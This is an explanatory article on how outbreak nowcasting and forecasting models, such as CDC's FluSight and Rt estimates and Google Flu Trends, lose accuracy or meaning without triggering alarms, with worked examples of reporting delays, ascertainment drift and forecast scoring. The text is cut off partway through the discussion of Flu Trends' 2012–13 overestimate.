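# Silent degradation of outbreak prediction and nowcasting models in public health surveillance

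## How disease counts reach a model, and what the model does with them

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about disease in a population. It relies on surveillance signals, which are regularly updated numbers such as reported cases, hospital admissions, emergency department visits or web searches for symptoms. Health agencies cannot count infections as they happen, and the signals arrive late and incomplete. Agencies therefore use statistical and machine-learning models to estimate how much disease there is now and how much to expect. Silent degradation occurs when such a model becomes wrong but keeps running and producing plausible numbers.

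### From infection to published number

Suppose someone in an American city catches influenza on Monday 16 November 2026. The observation process is the series of steps by which this infection enters a reported count, and the infection can drop out at any step.

Some infections never cause symptoms, which is one reason the true number of new infections stays hidden (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*). When flu does cause symptoms, they take about a day and a half on average to appear, according to *Behind the Model*, a technical page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

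Next the person has to seek care, and many people with flu stay at home. According to CDC figures, those who visit an emergency department do so about three and a half days after symptoms start, which puts this visit around Saturday 21 November. (The average gap between infection and visit is a little over eight days for COVID-19 and nearly ten for respiratory syncytial virus, or RSV.) Few cases lead to a hospital admission. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for that week estimates at least 4.6 million flu illnesses and 61,000 hospitalisations so far in the season, or roughly one admission for every 75 illnesses.

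If a clinician doesn't order a test, the visit can still count towards "influenza-like illness", which is defined by symptoms alone, but it cannot count as a confirmed case. A person or the hospital's software then has to report it. Case reports usually go from laboratories and health care systems to local health departments, then to states, and then to the national level (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022, *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*). Each step adds time. Data on emergency visits arrive faster because many hospitals send them automatically to CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program, in which participation is voluntary but widespread.

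Publication is the last step. CDC published its report on the week ending 21 November on 30 November, so our patient appears in the national data two weeks after infection at the earliest.

Ascertainment is the share of infections that end up in the reported count. It is nearly always well below one, but for many purposes this does not matter as long as the share stays steady. If one infection in fifty consistently leads to an emergency visit, a doubling of visits means a doubling of infections. CDC bases its trend estimates on emergency visits because it regards them as a quick signal and one of the most stable fractions of infections available. Deaths may take weeks or months to show up. Other signals miss infections at different stages. Measurements of virus in wastewater, for example, do not require anyone to feel ill, see a doctor or take a test.

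### One week, three reports

The reporting delay is the time between an event, such as the onset of a rash, and its appearance in the data. Delays differ from patient to patient, so the count for a given week rises gradually. A revision, which epidemiologists also call backfill, is a change to a published number due to late reports or corrections.

How much weekly counts change after they are first reported depends heavily on the disease and the reporting system. Beesley and colleagues reconstructed what weekly reports would have contained for more than 53,000 laboratory-confirmed dengue cases in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009. Only about 5% of a week's eventual cases were on record within a week of diagnosis, and most of the rest came in over the following six weeks. For influenza-like illness in the United States between 2010 and 2019, the first report already held roughly 70–90% of the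 eventual total. Revisions can also lower a count, as they often did in Vermont's data for the 2017–2018 season. This can happen when the system later excludes a provider.

The table gives an invented example, with a first report that is 80% complete, in the middle of the range for influenza-like illness.

| Date of report | Cases for the week ending 7 November | Share of the settled count |
|---|---|---|
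| 13 November | 800 | 80% |
| 20 November | 930 | 93% |
| 27 November | 1,000 | 100% |

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given past date, before later revisions. In the vintage of 20 November, the week ending 7 November has 930 cases. Anyone who downloads the data in December finds 1,000 cases for that week and can't see the earlier count unless somebody kept a copy. This matters when testing a model on past data.

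The most recent counts in a vintage can also show the wrong trend. Suppose cases rose by 10% in the following week, to 1,100. The report of 20 November contains 80% of them, or 880, and 930 for the week before, so cases appear to have fallen when they rose.

San Diego County's *Respiratory Virus Surveillance Report* (2026) lists this season's deaths by the week in which the county was notified of them and earlier seasons' deaths by the week in which people died. Both choices are reasonable, but they give curves of different shapes.

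### Three jobs for a model

A nowcast estimates the present level of disease from incomplete or indirect data. In the example above, a model that had learned the usual pattern would divide 880 by 0.80 and recover 1,100. CDC runs this general kind of nowcast on emergency visits for COVID-19, flu and RSV. The method suits signals whose delays are stable and predictable, according to CDC's training slides, *Nowcasts*.

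A forecast is a prediction of a surveillance signal in coming weeks. The best-known American example is FluSight, CDC's flu forecasting programme. On 30 November 2026, CDC reported that FluSight predicted between 10,900 and 41,400 new flu hospital admissions nationwide for the week ending 12 December. Health agencies also use scenario models, which compare possible futures under different assumptions rather than predict what will happen.

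Outbreak detection is a simpler task than nowcasting or forecasting, and it can work on diseases that nobody forecasts. The model compares the latest count with the count expected from past data and raises a flag when the excess is too large to attribute to chance. American health departments do this with ESSENCE, software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that runs on the same feed of emergency visits. It produces a warning for a particular day and place, which a person then has to investigate, rather than an estimate of how many people are ill.

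### CDC's local trend site

In early October 2026 CDC launched a website with local estimates for respiratory viruses. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) described it as a forecasting site. Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, linked to the page, CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, which the agency had first published in August 2024. Since June 2026 the page has included estimates for areas smaller than a state, called health service areas, which are groups of neighbouring counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals.

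"Forecasting" is a loose description, since the site shows which way infections are moving now. It uses the reproduction number, Rt, which is the average number of new infections that each infectious person causes at time t. Infections are growing when Rt is above 1 and declining when it is below 1.

Nobody can observe Rt, so CDC's model works back to it from emergency visits. It first produces a nowcast, correcting for reporting delay, for the day of the week and for the overall number of visits to emergency departments. It then projects visits two weeks ahead. Since today's infections are the source of some of next week's visits, the model shifts the whole curve back by the average delay from infection to visit, and the result approximates infections now. Finally it applies what epidemiologists call the renewal equation:

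Rt = I(t) / [ω(1)·I(t−1) + ω(2)·I(t−2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and ω(s) is the probability that someone transmits the infection s days after catching it. The denominator is a weighted count of the people who could have caused today's infections. If there are 120 new infections today and the weighted count is 100, Rt is 1.2.

The model gives a distribution of plausible values, which CDC converts into a label. The label is "growing" if more than 90% of the distribution lies above 1, "likely growing" if 75% to 90% does, and "not changing" if 25% to 75% does. Two matching labels cover decline. Halliburton reported the figures for Missouri in October. The state's probability of growth was 84% for COVID-19, which made it "likely growing", and over 99% for flu. But some counties in the middle of the state had only a 58% probability of flu growth, so they were labelled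 "not changing". Local estimates are useful because they show such differences. In areas with few visits, the model relies more on data from the rest of the state and from places to which people commute, so a local estimate partly reflects conditions elsewhere.

The site's Rt estimates show whether infections are rising or falling, not how many there are, so an area with very little flu can be "growing" while one with full wards is "declining". The site's main claimed benefit is identifying peaks earlier, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for its general soundness. CDC told reporters that the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier locally. The comparison on its technical page is more modest, with the new model matching or exceeding the old one at predicting one week ahead in the 2024–2025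 season.

### How forecasters express uncertainty, and how others score it

A single-number forecast doesn't show a planner how wrong it might be, so epidemic forecasters publish prediction intervals. A 50% interval is a range that should contain the outcome half the time, and a 95% interval should contain it 19 times in 20. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals. If a model's 95% intervals contain the outcome in only 70 weeks out of 100, the model is overconfident.

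Most American forecasts of this kind pass through a forecast hub, a shared platform where teams submit predictions in a common format. CDC uses three, for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. FluSight, the flu hub, received hospital admission forecasts from 34 teams and 53 models last season, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). Teams submit before anyone knows the outcome, so the scoring is prospective. CDC combines the submissions into an ensemble, a single prediction built from many models, and uses it in its public statements. The idea is that the models make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

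The hub also needs a baseline, a deliberately simple model that a useful model must beat. FluSight's baseline predicts the same number of admissions as the previous week. This is harder to beat than it sounds, because flu seldom changes much in a week except when cases are rising or falling quickly. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, used a standard time-series model as its baseline instead, so its relative scores are not directly comparable with FluSight's.

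Coverage alone cannot rank models. A forecast of "between zero and a million admissions" would have perfect coverage and no value. The interval score deals with this by charging for width and for misses together. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and an outcome y:

IS = (u − l), plus (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or plus (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

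Lower scores are better. The penalty for a miss grows with the interval's confidence level. Each unit by which the observed value falls outside the interval adds 4 to the score for a 50% interval (α = 0.5) and 40 for a 95% interval (α = 0.05).

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the error of the median, m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for epidemic forecasts during the first months of COVID-19. With K intervals, the usual version is

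WIS = [½·|y − m| + (α₁/2)·IS₁ + … + (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½).

Forecasters commonly use eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, but two are enough for an example worked by hand. Suppose a model predicts a median of 20,000 admissions, with a 50% interval of 16,000 to 24,000 and a 95% interval of 10,000 to 34,000. The baseline, based on last week's 18,000 admissions, has a 50% interval of 16,000 to 20,000 and a 95% interval of 11,000 to 25,000. Actual admissions are 26,000.

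| | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Interval score, 50% | 8,000 + 4 × 2,000 = 16,000 | 4,000 + 4 × 6,000 = 28,000 |
| Interval score, 95% | 24,000 | 14,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 54,000 |
| WIS | (3,000 + 4,000 + 600) / 2.5 = 3,040 | (4,000 + 7,000 + 1,350) / 2.5 = 4,940 |

The model's relative WIS, its score divided by the baseline's, is about 0.62, and anything below 1 beats the baseline. The calculation for a whole season is more elaborate, but the result is interpreted the same way. WIS is measured in admissions. If the model had predicted 20,000 with no spread, its WIS would have been 6,000, the absolute error, so including a range of uncertainty in the forecast halved the score here. WIS is also a proper score, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

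### What people decide with these numbers

CDC presents the forecasts as a planning aid. Its *FluSight* material mentions allocating resources for communications, prevention and control, and *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*, also from CDC, adds preparing for surges in hospital demand.

Different decisions depend on different model outputs. A hospital that sets its nursing rosters weeks ahead needs a forecast of admissions, and it has reason to look at the upper end of the interval, because having too few nurses is usually worse than having a few too many. The upper end of FluSight's range for 12 December is nearly four times the lower end. For a county planning extra vaccine clinics, timing matters more than the exact height of the peak. Flu vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, so a clinic that opens once the wards are full opens too late to protect many of the people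 it serves. The county needs an early sign of growth, which Rt provides.

Public warnings combine the level of disease activity with its direction. On 4 December 2026, CDC's *Respiratory Illnesses Data Channel* (2026), a weekly summary for the general public, described acute respiratory illness as "moderate and increasing nationally", alongside advice on prevention and treatment. The page shows no uncertainty interval or vintage date, though readers may rely on it when deciding whether to get vaccinated or postpone visiting an elderly relative.

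## What silent degradation means, and what it does not

Silent degradation is a lasting loss of accuracy or meaning in a model that keeps running and triggers no ordinary alarm. The term excludes temporary losses, outages, and failures that ordinary alarms catch. Readers of CDC's weekly summary cannot check whether the models behind it still work as well as they did at launch.

A drop in accuracy counts as degradation only if it lasts. A well-calibrated 95% interval misses one week in twenty on average, so a single bad week is weak evidence of degradation. Some nowcasts in Germany's forecast hub ran too high in early January 2025 because of the Christmas break, according to *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026). If an error like this disappears after the holiday weeks, the model has not degraded.

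The model also has to be worse than it was at launch. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, expresses this condition as an inequality:

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

Here m is a performance measure for which higher is better, f is the model, D_t is recent data, D_val is the developers' validation data, and δ is a tolerance that someone must choose in advance. The signs reverse for WIS, where lower is better. Suppose a model had a relative WIS of 0.62 when an agency adopted it, and the agency tolerates an increase of 0.15. The model counts as degraded once its relative WIS stays above 0.77. Raw WIS would be a poor choice because it rises with the number of admissions, so every bad winter would look like degradation.

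Degradation is silent only if the output remains plausible and none of the agency's routine checks flags a problem. Any analyst would question a forecast of minus 300 admissions, but a forecast of 20,000 for a week that brings 26,000 would look reasonable. Most routine checks are for crashed programs, missing files or impossible values. If an agency scores its forecasts every week, that scoring is a routine check too.

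The definition covers what a prediction means as well as its accuracy, because a model can keep predicting a reported number correctly while the amount of disease that number represents changes.

### Outages, wide intervals and models that never worked

An outage is a loud failure. The page is blank or the date on it is last month's, and someone telephones.

A model is working properly if its intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, even if they are wide enough to frustrate a hospital manager, as FluSight's range for 12 December may be.

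A model that never performed well has not degraded. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the earlier season and 12 of 18 in the later one. An agency should drop a model that never worked, but if a model used to work, it is worth finding out what changed. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, is the best-known example of a model that had once looked good. It kept publishing estimates while they ran well above CDC's.

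### Infections times ascertainment

The simplest way to see how a model can lose meaning is to write the reported count as a product:

reported cases = infections × ascertainment

Either factor can change. *What you saw is what you got?* (2024) splits ascertainment into infections that people discover because they have symptoms and infections found through voluntary testing. Ascertainment therefore falls if fewer people volunteer for tests, even when nothing about the disease has changed.

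Suppose infections start at 10,000 a week and grow by 20% a week, while ascertainment falls from 25% to about 14.5%.

| Week | Infections | Ascertainment | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 25.0% | 2,500 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 20.8% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 14,400 | 17.4% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 17,280 | 14.5% | 2,500 |

If reported cases stay flat for three weeks while infections rise by 73%, a point forecast of "no change" in reported cases is exactly right each week. Its weighted interval score (WIS) is zero, the best possible. A model estimating Rt from these reports would put it at about 1 and label the epidemic "not changing".

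The example is extreme because the two movements cancel exactly, but the mechanism is real. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes a version of it. At the start of an outbreak, public health teams have time to record when each patient's symptoms began. As cases mount, they can't keep this up, so the share of cases with a recorded onset date falls and the epidemic curve looks flatter than the true one. The mpox team knew this but did not correct for it, because they needed a working product quickly.

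A one-time change in ascertainment distorts estimates differently from a continuing decline. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) considers a country that suddenly tests 20% more of its infections. The study's model can treat the jump as a single random shock of log 1.2, or about 0.18, which raises every later case number. Growth looks too fast once, and the level stays too high afterward. In the table above, ascertainment falls every week, so growth looks too slow every week. If the decline stopped at 14.5%, reports would jump to 3,000 in week 4 and the rise would become visible. But dividing by the old 25% would give an estimate of 12,000 infections when there were about 20,700.

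### Why the counts alone cannot reveal it

Thakkar (2022), in *A modeling approach for estimating dynamic measles case detection rates*, gives the algebra. Let C be reported cases, r ascertainment, and R the reproduction number from one period to the next. In simplified form:

C(t) / C(t−1) = [r(t) / r(t−1)] × R

In the worked example, the left side is 1 because r shrank by a factor of 1.2 while R was 1.2. It would also be 1 if ascertainment and infections were both steady, or if infections fell by 10% while ascertainment rose by 11%. Waiting for more data does not help, because each new week adds one observation and two unknowns.

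Distinguishing a change in reporting from a change in infections requires information beyond the case count. Thakkar used birth records and the ages of patients to do this for measles reports from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966, before there was a vaccine, when nearly every child caught the disease. Birth records show how many children were due to be infected, and the ages at which children fell ill show roughly when. Together they give an expected number of infections for each year, and dividing reported cases by that number gives the reporting rate. The estimated rate drifted down over the period, which includes the founding of the National Health Service in 1948, although a constant rate also fits within the uncertainty. Thakkar had only one age distribution, from 1950, and had to assume it held for all 23 years. He also notes that the lack of a vaccine limits how directly the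 results apply to the present.

A second signal can also reveal a problem without identifying its cause. If 1% of infections in the worked example lead to a hospital admission, admissions go from 100 to 120, 144 and 173 while reported cases stay flat. This mismatch calls for investigation, but an increase in the severity of the disease could also explain it.

Modellers can also stop treating reports as complete. *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes* (2026), which links virus in wastewater to hospital admissions, runs its analysis three ways, treating reported cases as equal to true infections, as a lower bound in periods when testing was restricted, or as a lower bound throughout. A lower bound avoids assuming that every infection is reported, but a lower bound of 2,500 is true in every week of the table, so it does not show the trend. The middle option also requires a known date on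 which testing changed, and a gradual decline has no such date. Memon and colleagues conclude more broadly that forecasting alone cannot close the gap between the data and the epidemic, and that models should represent transmission and the observation process separately.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers have their own vocabulary for this. Let x be a model's inputs and y the quantity it estimates. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of x, label shift is a change in the distribution of y, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between them, P(y|x). Under label shift, the inputs that go with any given outcome stay the same, and under concept drift they do not, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains. (Usage varies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*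 (2025) applies "label drift" to shifts in a model's own predictions.)

For a nowcast that takes reported cases as x and estimates infections as y, the terms correspond to the two factors like this:

| What happens | Machine-learning term | Result for a model that divides reports by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Infections rise, ascertainment is steady | Label shift | Still right |
| Infections move between groups, ascertainment within each group is steady | Covariate shift, if the group is an input | Wrong, unless the model has a separate rate for each group |
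| Ascertainment falls | Concept drift | Wrong |

Whether an event counts as covariate shift or concept drift can depend on the model's inputs. Suppose a system detects 40% of infections in children and 20% in adults, and there are 10,000 infections a week. When 8,000 of them are in adults, the system reports 2,400 cases. If the outbreak moves into schools and 8,000 are in children, it reports 3,600. A model that takes age as an input divides each group's cases by its own detection rate and gets 10,000 both times. A model that receives only the total and divides by the old average rate of 24% estimates 15,000 after the change. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* similarly points out that most earlier definitions of covariate shift assumed that P(y|x) stays fixed, but it need not, because an unmeasured predictor may affect both the inputs and their relationship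 to the outcome.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a case of concept drift in hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People with milder illness stayed away while complications from the virus brought in sicker patients, which disrupted models that predicted bed occupancy.

Shifts also differ in speed. Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, distinguish sudden drift, such as when a hospital stops recording an item, from incremental drift, which moves gradually in one direction, and recurring drift, such as the flu season. Sudden drift tends to leave a step in the chart, but the drift in the worked example is incremental and leaves no visible mark.

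Statistical tests for these shifts are well developed, but the direct tests for concept drift compare inputs with true outcomes, and nobody observes the true number of infections. A forecasting model avoids that problem because its y is next week's reported count, which does become available. In the worked example, however, the reported count is 2,500 every week. The inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them all stay the same, so a drift detector that runs on the reports cannot detect that the relationship between reports and infections has changed.

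### Missed turning points

The definition is easy to apply to an invented example but harder to apply to forecasts that miss the start or peak of a wave.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted between August 2020 and December 2021, covering one to four weeks ahead. It classified each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or lowest point, according to Rt. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the actual outcome less than half the time. Most of the forecasts still scored better than a simple baseline overall, so season averages would have made them look more reliable than they were during those phases.

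FluSight shows a milder form of the same problem. In the 2025–26 season, flu admissions began to climb in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. In CDC's evaluation, the ensemble ranked 7th of 39 models and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Yet its 50% and 95% national intervals both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

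The ensemble's ranking is weak evidence of degradation, because a rank depends on the competition and the field has grown. The ensemble came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, and only one model beat it in 2023–24. Google's model ranked first in 2025–26, as Shamsi reported for the company in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026). The ensemble's seventh place out of 39 is also a higher relative position than its fifth place out of 18.

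These failures are better explained by a standing limit of the models than by degradation. The COVID-19 forecasts failed in the first winter after launch and again in each later wave, so they never had a period of reliably catching growth from which to decline. For flu, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* described misses at the same two points, when the 50% interval failed to capture the increase in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024. In Germany, with different models and a different health system, Schienle found that forecasts were well calibrated overall in 2024–25, but many models had severe respiratory admissions peaking in late January, when the actual peak came in mid-February. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that the CDC ensemble was among the top performers in all ten seasons they analysed, and that teams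 that had taken part for longer tended to do better.

The limit was also disclosed, so it was not silent. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) warned readers that ensemble forecasts "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

However, CDC's account of 2023–24 mentions only the 50% interval missing the turns, whereas in 2025–26 the 95% interval missed them too. That could be an early sign of decay, or the later season may have moved faster. We can't tell which from the long record, because Hines and colleagues had to use different scores for the older seasons, when teams forecast influenza-like illness, and the recent ones, when teams forecast hospital admissions.

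Better evidence would come from comparing coverage and relative WIS across seasons, using only the growth weeks and the same target, and allowing for how steeply admissions rose. Equally poor results each year would indicate a limit, while worsening results would indicate degradation. Ensembles are harder to assess because their member models change every season. Running a fixed set of members alongside the current one would separate changes in the models from changes in the world.

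### Can a model that is scored every week degrade silently?

FluSight scores its models prospectively against real outcomes, which suggests an argument that silent degradation is impossible there:

1. For every forecast, a settled number arrives in time to matter.
2. That number still measures what it measured at launch.
3. If the model gets worse, its score gets worse too.

So a model that is scored every week cannot degrade silently.

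The argument has some force, but each of its premises can fail. CDC's routine scoring of the COVID-19 case forecasts showed as early as November 2020 that the ensemble's intervals were far too narrow. Most clinical AI has no such check, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* notes that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running.

Settled numbers can come too late to help during the season. A four-week-ahead forecast can't be scored for at least four weeks, and even then the outcome data are provisional. In the earlier backfill example, the first report held only 880 of the week's 1,100 cases. A perfect forecast of 1,100 would have looked 25% too high that week, and a forecast that was 20% too low would have looked perfect. For 2023–24, CDC scored the whole season against data published on 3 May 2024, two days after submissions closed. Its evaluation of 2025–26 appeared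 on 30 September 2026, more than four months after the last forecast, which was soon enough to improve next year's model but too late to help a hospital in January.

Researchers have proposed ways to monitor a model before outcomes are known. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes comparing the distribution of a model's recent outputs with that of an earlier period and raising a flag when the gap exceeds a threshold. For flu, this would raise a flag every December because admissions rise then. Agencies need a test that ignores harmless shifts, which *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) aims to provide. Its method worked on image and health care datasets, but to work on epidemic forecasts it would have to handle outcomes that swing widely every year.

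The settled number may also come to represent a different number of infections. In the worked example, the reference data arrive on time and need no revision, yet the score remains perfect while infections rise by 73%. This is the most serious of the three objections because scoring more often or more carefully does not address it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a reported COVID-19 case changed over time and differed between states, and that laboratory capacity and home testing also affected reporting. Their results hardly changed when they excluded the weeks whose counts had later been revised, which is reassuring about revisions, but this check does not test whether a case in late 2021 represented the same number of infections as a case in 2020.

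Finally, a model's average score can stay good while the model gets worse in the phases or places that matter. In a hypothetical 30-week season with four weeks of rapid growth, the model's 95% intervals might have 97% coverage in the quiet weeks and 80% in the growth weeks, which averages to about 95%. If coverage in the growth weeks halves to 40% the next year and stays the same in the quiet weeks, the average falls only to about 89%.

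Overall scores can also hide poor forecasts for particular places. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can conceal drift within vulnerable groups. FluSight has some protection against this because CDC publishes relative WIS for each jurisdiction, and the ensemble beat the baseline in all of them in both 2023–24 and 2025–26. In 2023–24, however, small jurisdictions such as Alaska had worse relative scores than large ones such as Texas. CDC also left the national forecasts out of that season's main analysis because their counts are so much larger, so errors in those forecasts would not have affected the ranking.

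*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a method for finding the subgroups in which a model has decayed most. Someone must still choose the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in performance beforehand. For an epidemic forecast, the weeks of epidemic growth are the obvious subgroup to choose, though each season provides only a handful of them to judge from.

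## When people change how they search, test and seek care

A surveillance signal can change its meaning when people change their habits. They may stop seeing a doctor about a cough, test themselves at home, or ask a chatbot what they used to type into a search engine. These are behavioural shifts, as are changes in how people mix. Changes in mixing affect how much disease there is, while changes in searching, testing and care-seeking mostly affect how much of it is counted.

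### Fewer infections or fewer visits

After widespread restrictions began in Ontario in March 2020, hospital admissions for influenza and RSV fell to historically low levels in every age group, according to *Social disparities and the COVID-19, influenza, and RSV 'tripledemic' in Ontario, Canada* (2026). COVID-19 accounted for a substantial share of respiratory admissions over the same period, so people with severe breathing problems were evidently still going to hospital. The most likely explanation is that flu and RSV had nearly stopped spreading. A forecast fitted to earlier winters would have failed, but flu admissions still reflected how much flu was spreading, as they had before.

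A fall in doctor visits can mean that fewer people are infected or that fewer infected people seek care. Suppose 10,000 people catch flu in a week and 40% of them see a doctor, which makes 4,000 visits. If school closures cut infections to 6,000, visits fall to 2,400. If infections stay at 10,000 but only 24% of those infected see a doctor, visits also fall to 2,400. A model that receives only visit counts gives the same estimate in both cases.

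The mistake shows up later in hospital admissions. If one infection in 100 leads to admission, the hospital gets 60 patients in the first case and 100 in the second. If infections in the second case are growing by 20% a week, visits will soon rise again, while a model that extends the recent decline predicts a further fall. The same news can cause both changes at once, since someone frightened by an outbreak may avoid both parties and waiting rooms.

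Web searches have an additional weakness, which is that people who aren't ill produce some of them. Here is an invented town of 100,000 people:

| | Searches by ill people | Searches by well people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 30% of 2,000 = 600 | 0.1% of 98,000 = 98 | 698 |
| Illness doubles | 30% of 4,000 = 1,200 | 0.1% of 96,000 = 96 | 1,296 |
| Heavy news coverage, same illness | 30% of 2,000 = 600 | 0.71% of 98,000 = 696 | 1,296 |

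Well people far outnumber ill people, so flu can appear to have doubled if the news coverage prompts only about one more in every 160 well people to look it up.

### Fifty million queries and 1,152 data points

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate CDC's figure for influenza-like illness from search counts. That figure is the share of visits to ILINet, a national network of clinics, made by people with a fever and a cough or sore throat. CDC published it with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google could count searches within about a day.

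Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe how Google built the model. Its engineers took weekly counts for the 50 million most common searches in the United States, compared each one with CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 that matched best. The combined share of all searches that these queries made up, Q, then gave the estimated share of doctor visits, I:

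logit(I) = a + b × logit(Q), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

When both shares are small and b is close to 1, doubling Q doubles I. The constants a and b stay the same until someone refits the model, so the last two rows of the table above would give nearly the same flu estimate.

To build Google Flu Trends, engineers matched 50 million candidate search queries to just 1,152 CDC data points, so many queries would fit by chance. Flu makes this worse because it comes every winter, as do many unrelated things. Searches about high school basketball followed CDC's figures closely enough that the developers had to remove them by hand. That got rid of the obvious mismatches, but a medical-sounding query that tracked winter just as closely would have stayed in.

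Google tested the model on one season of data it had held back. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, took the good result as a sign that the model was not overfitted. But searches about school basketball rise in the held-out winter too, so a model that detects winter rather than flu could still do well on an ordinary flu season. An outbreak in spring can show which of the two a model is detecting.

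### The missed wave of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in spring 2009. In New York City, flu-like illness rose to 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York never went above 1.4%. National Flu Trends estimates from May to August stayed below the level Olson and colleagues would expect without an epidemic.

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and CDC, looked for the reason in the search queries. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, while searches about flu symptoms made up only 8%. In 2009 people searched for complications less often than expected from the amount of illness. The query "symptoms of flu" still tracked CDC's data well, but "symptoms of pneumonia" fell far below it. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people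 may use different words for a flu they catch in summer.

Google released a new version of Flu Trends on 24 September 2009, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original model, and queries about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the volume. Google also replaced its published estimates for past weeks with the new model's. The revised national curve followed the spring wave closely, although the model running at the time had missed it, and only a saved copy of the old estimates would have shown the miss.

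Olson and colleagues found that the usual measure of success, R², also hid the errors. R² is the squared correlation between Flu Trends and CDC's figures, and it equals 1 when plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The table compares R² with the amount of flu-like illness above the seasonal baseline, which the paper calls excess illness.

| Period, United States | Model | R² | Excess illness, Flu Trends as a share of CDC's |
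|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original, live | 0.91 | 3% |
| Spring 2009 | Updated, fitted afterwards | 0.84 | 94% |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated, live | 0.98 (2009–10 season) | 74% |
| 2012–13 season | Updated, live | 0.90 | 268% |

The live model that missed the spring wave had a higher R² than the one that reproduced it. Correlation measures how closely two curves rise and fall together, regardless of how far each one moves. In New York City, the original model's estimates rose by about 0.05 percentage points for every one-point rise in the city's own data, yet R² was 0.78.

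Cook and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.29 for roughly the same wave. They excluded the two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous press attention, but the national spike in doctor visits fell in those weeks. That probably explains most of the difference between the two results. Including or excluding two weeks of data could therefore make the same model look excellent or useless.

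### Too high in 100 weeks out of 108

The updated Flu Trends model did well at first, with a national R² of 0.95 in the 2010–11 season. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, but few people noticed. In the week of 13 January 2013, the model estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits. CDC's figure was 4.52%, down from a peak of 6.1% three weeks earlier. *Nature* reported the discrepancy that February.

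The degradation was silent even though the reference data were available throughout, a week or two behind. In principle, the errors were also easy to correct. A model that was too high last week would probably be too high this week, so a comparison with CDC's latest report would have shown roughly how much to subtract. The errors were hard to spot from the estimates alone because, although a reading above 10% was unusual, CDC's own figure had reached 7.7% in autumn 2009.

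Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year and would continue to. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists revisions to the American model in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014, but none between the first two. Google may have reviewed the model in those years and seen no need to change it. A correlation around 0.9 would have supported that decision.

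### A media panic or a changed search engine

Google attributed Flu Trends' overestimate in the 2012–13 season to news coverage, which it said led people who weren't ill to search for flu. The season was early and fairly severe, and New York State declared a public health emergency in January. Flu Trends had detectors meant to filter out sudden spikes in searches, but Google had designed them for spikes lasting three to seven days. This one lasted longer, so the model counted the extra searches as flu.

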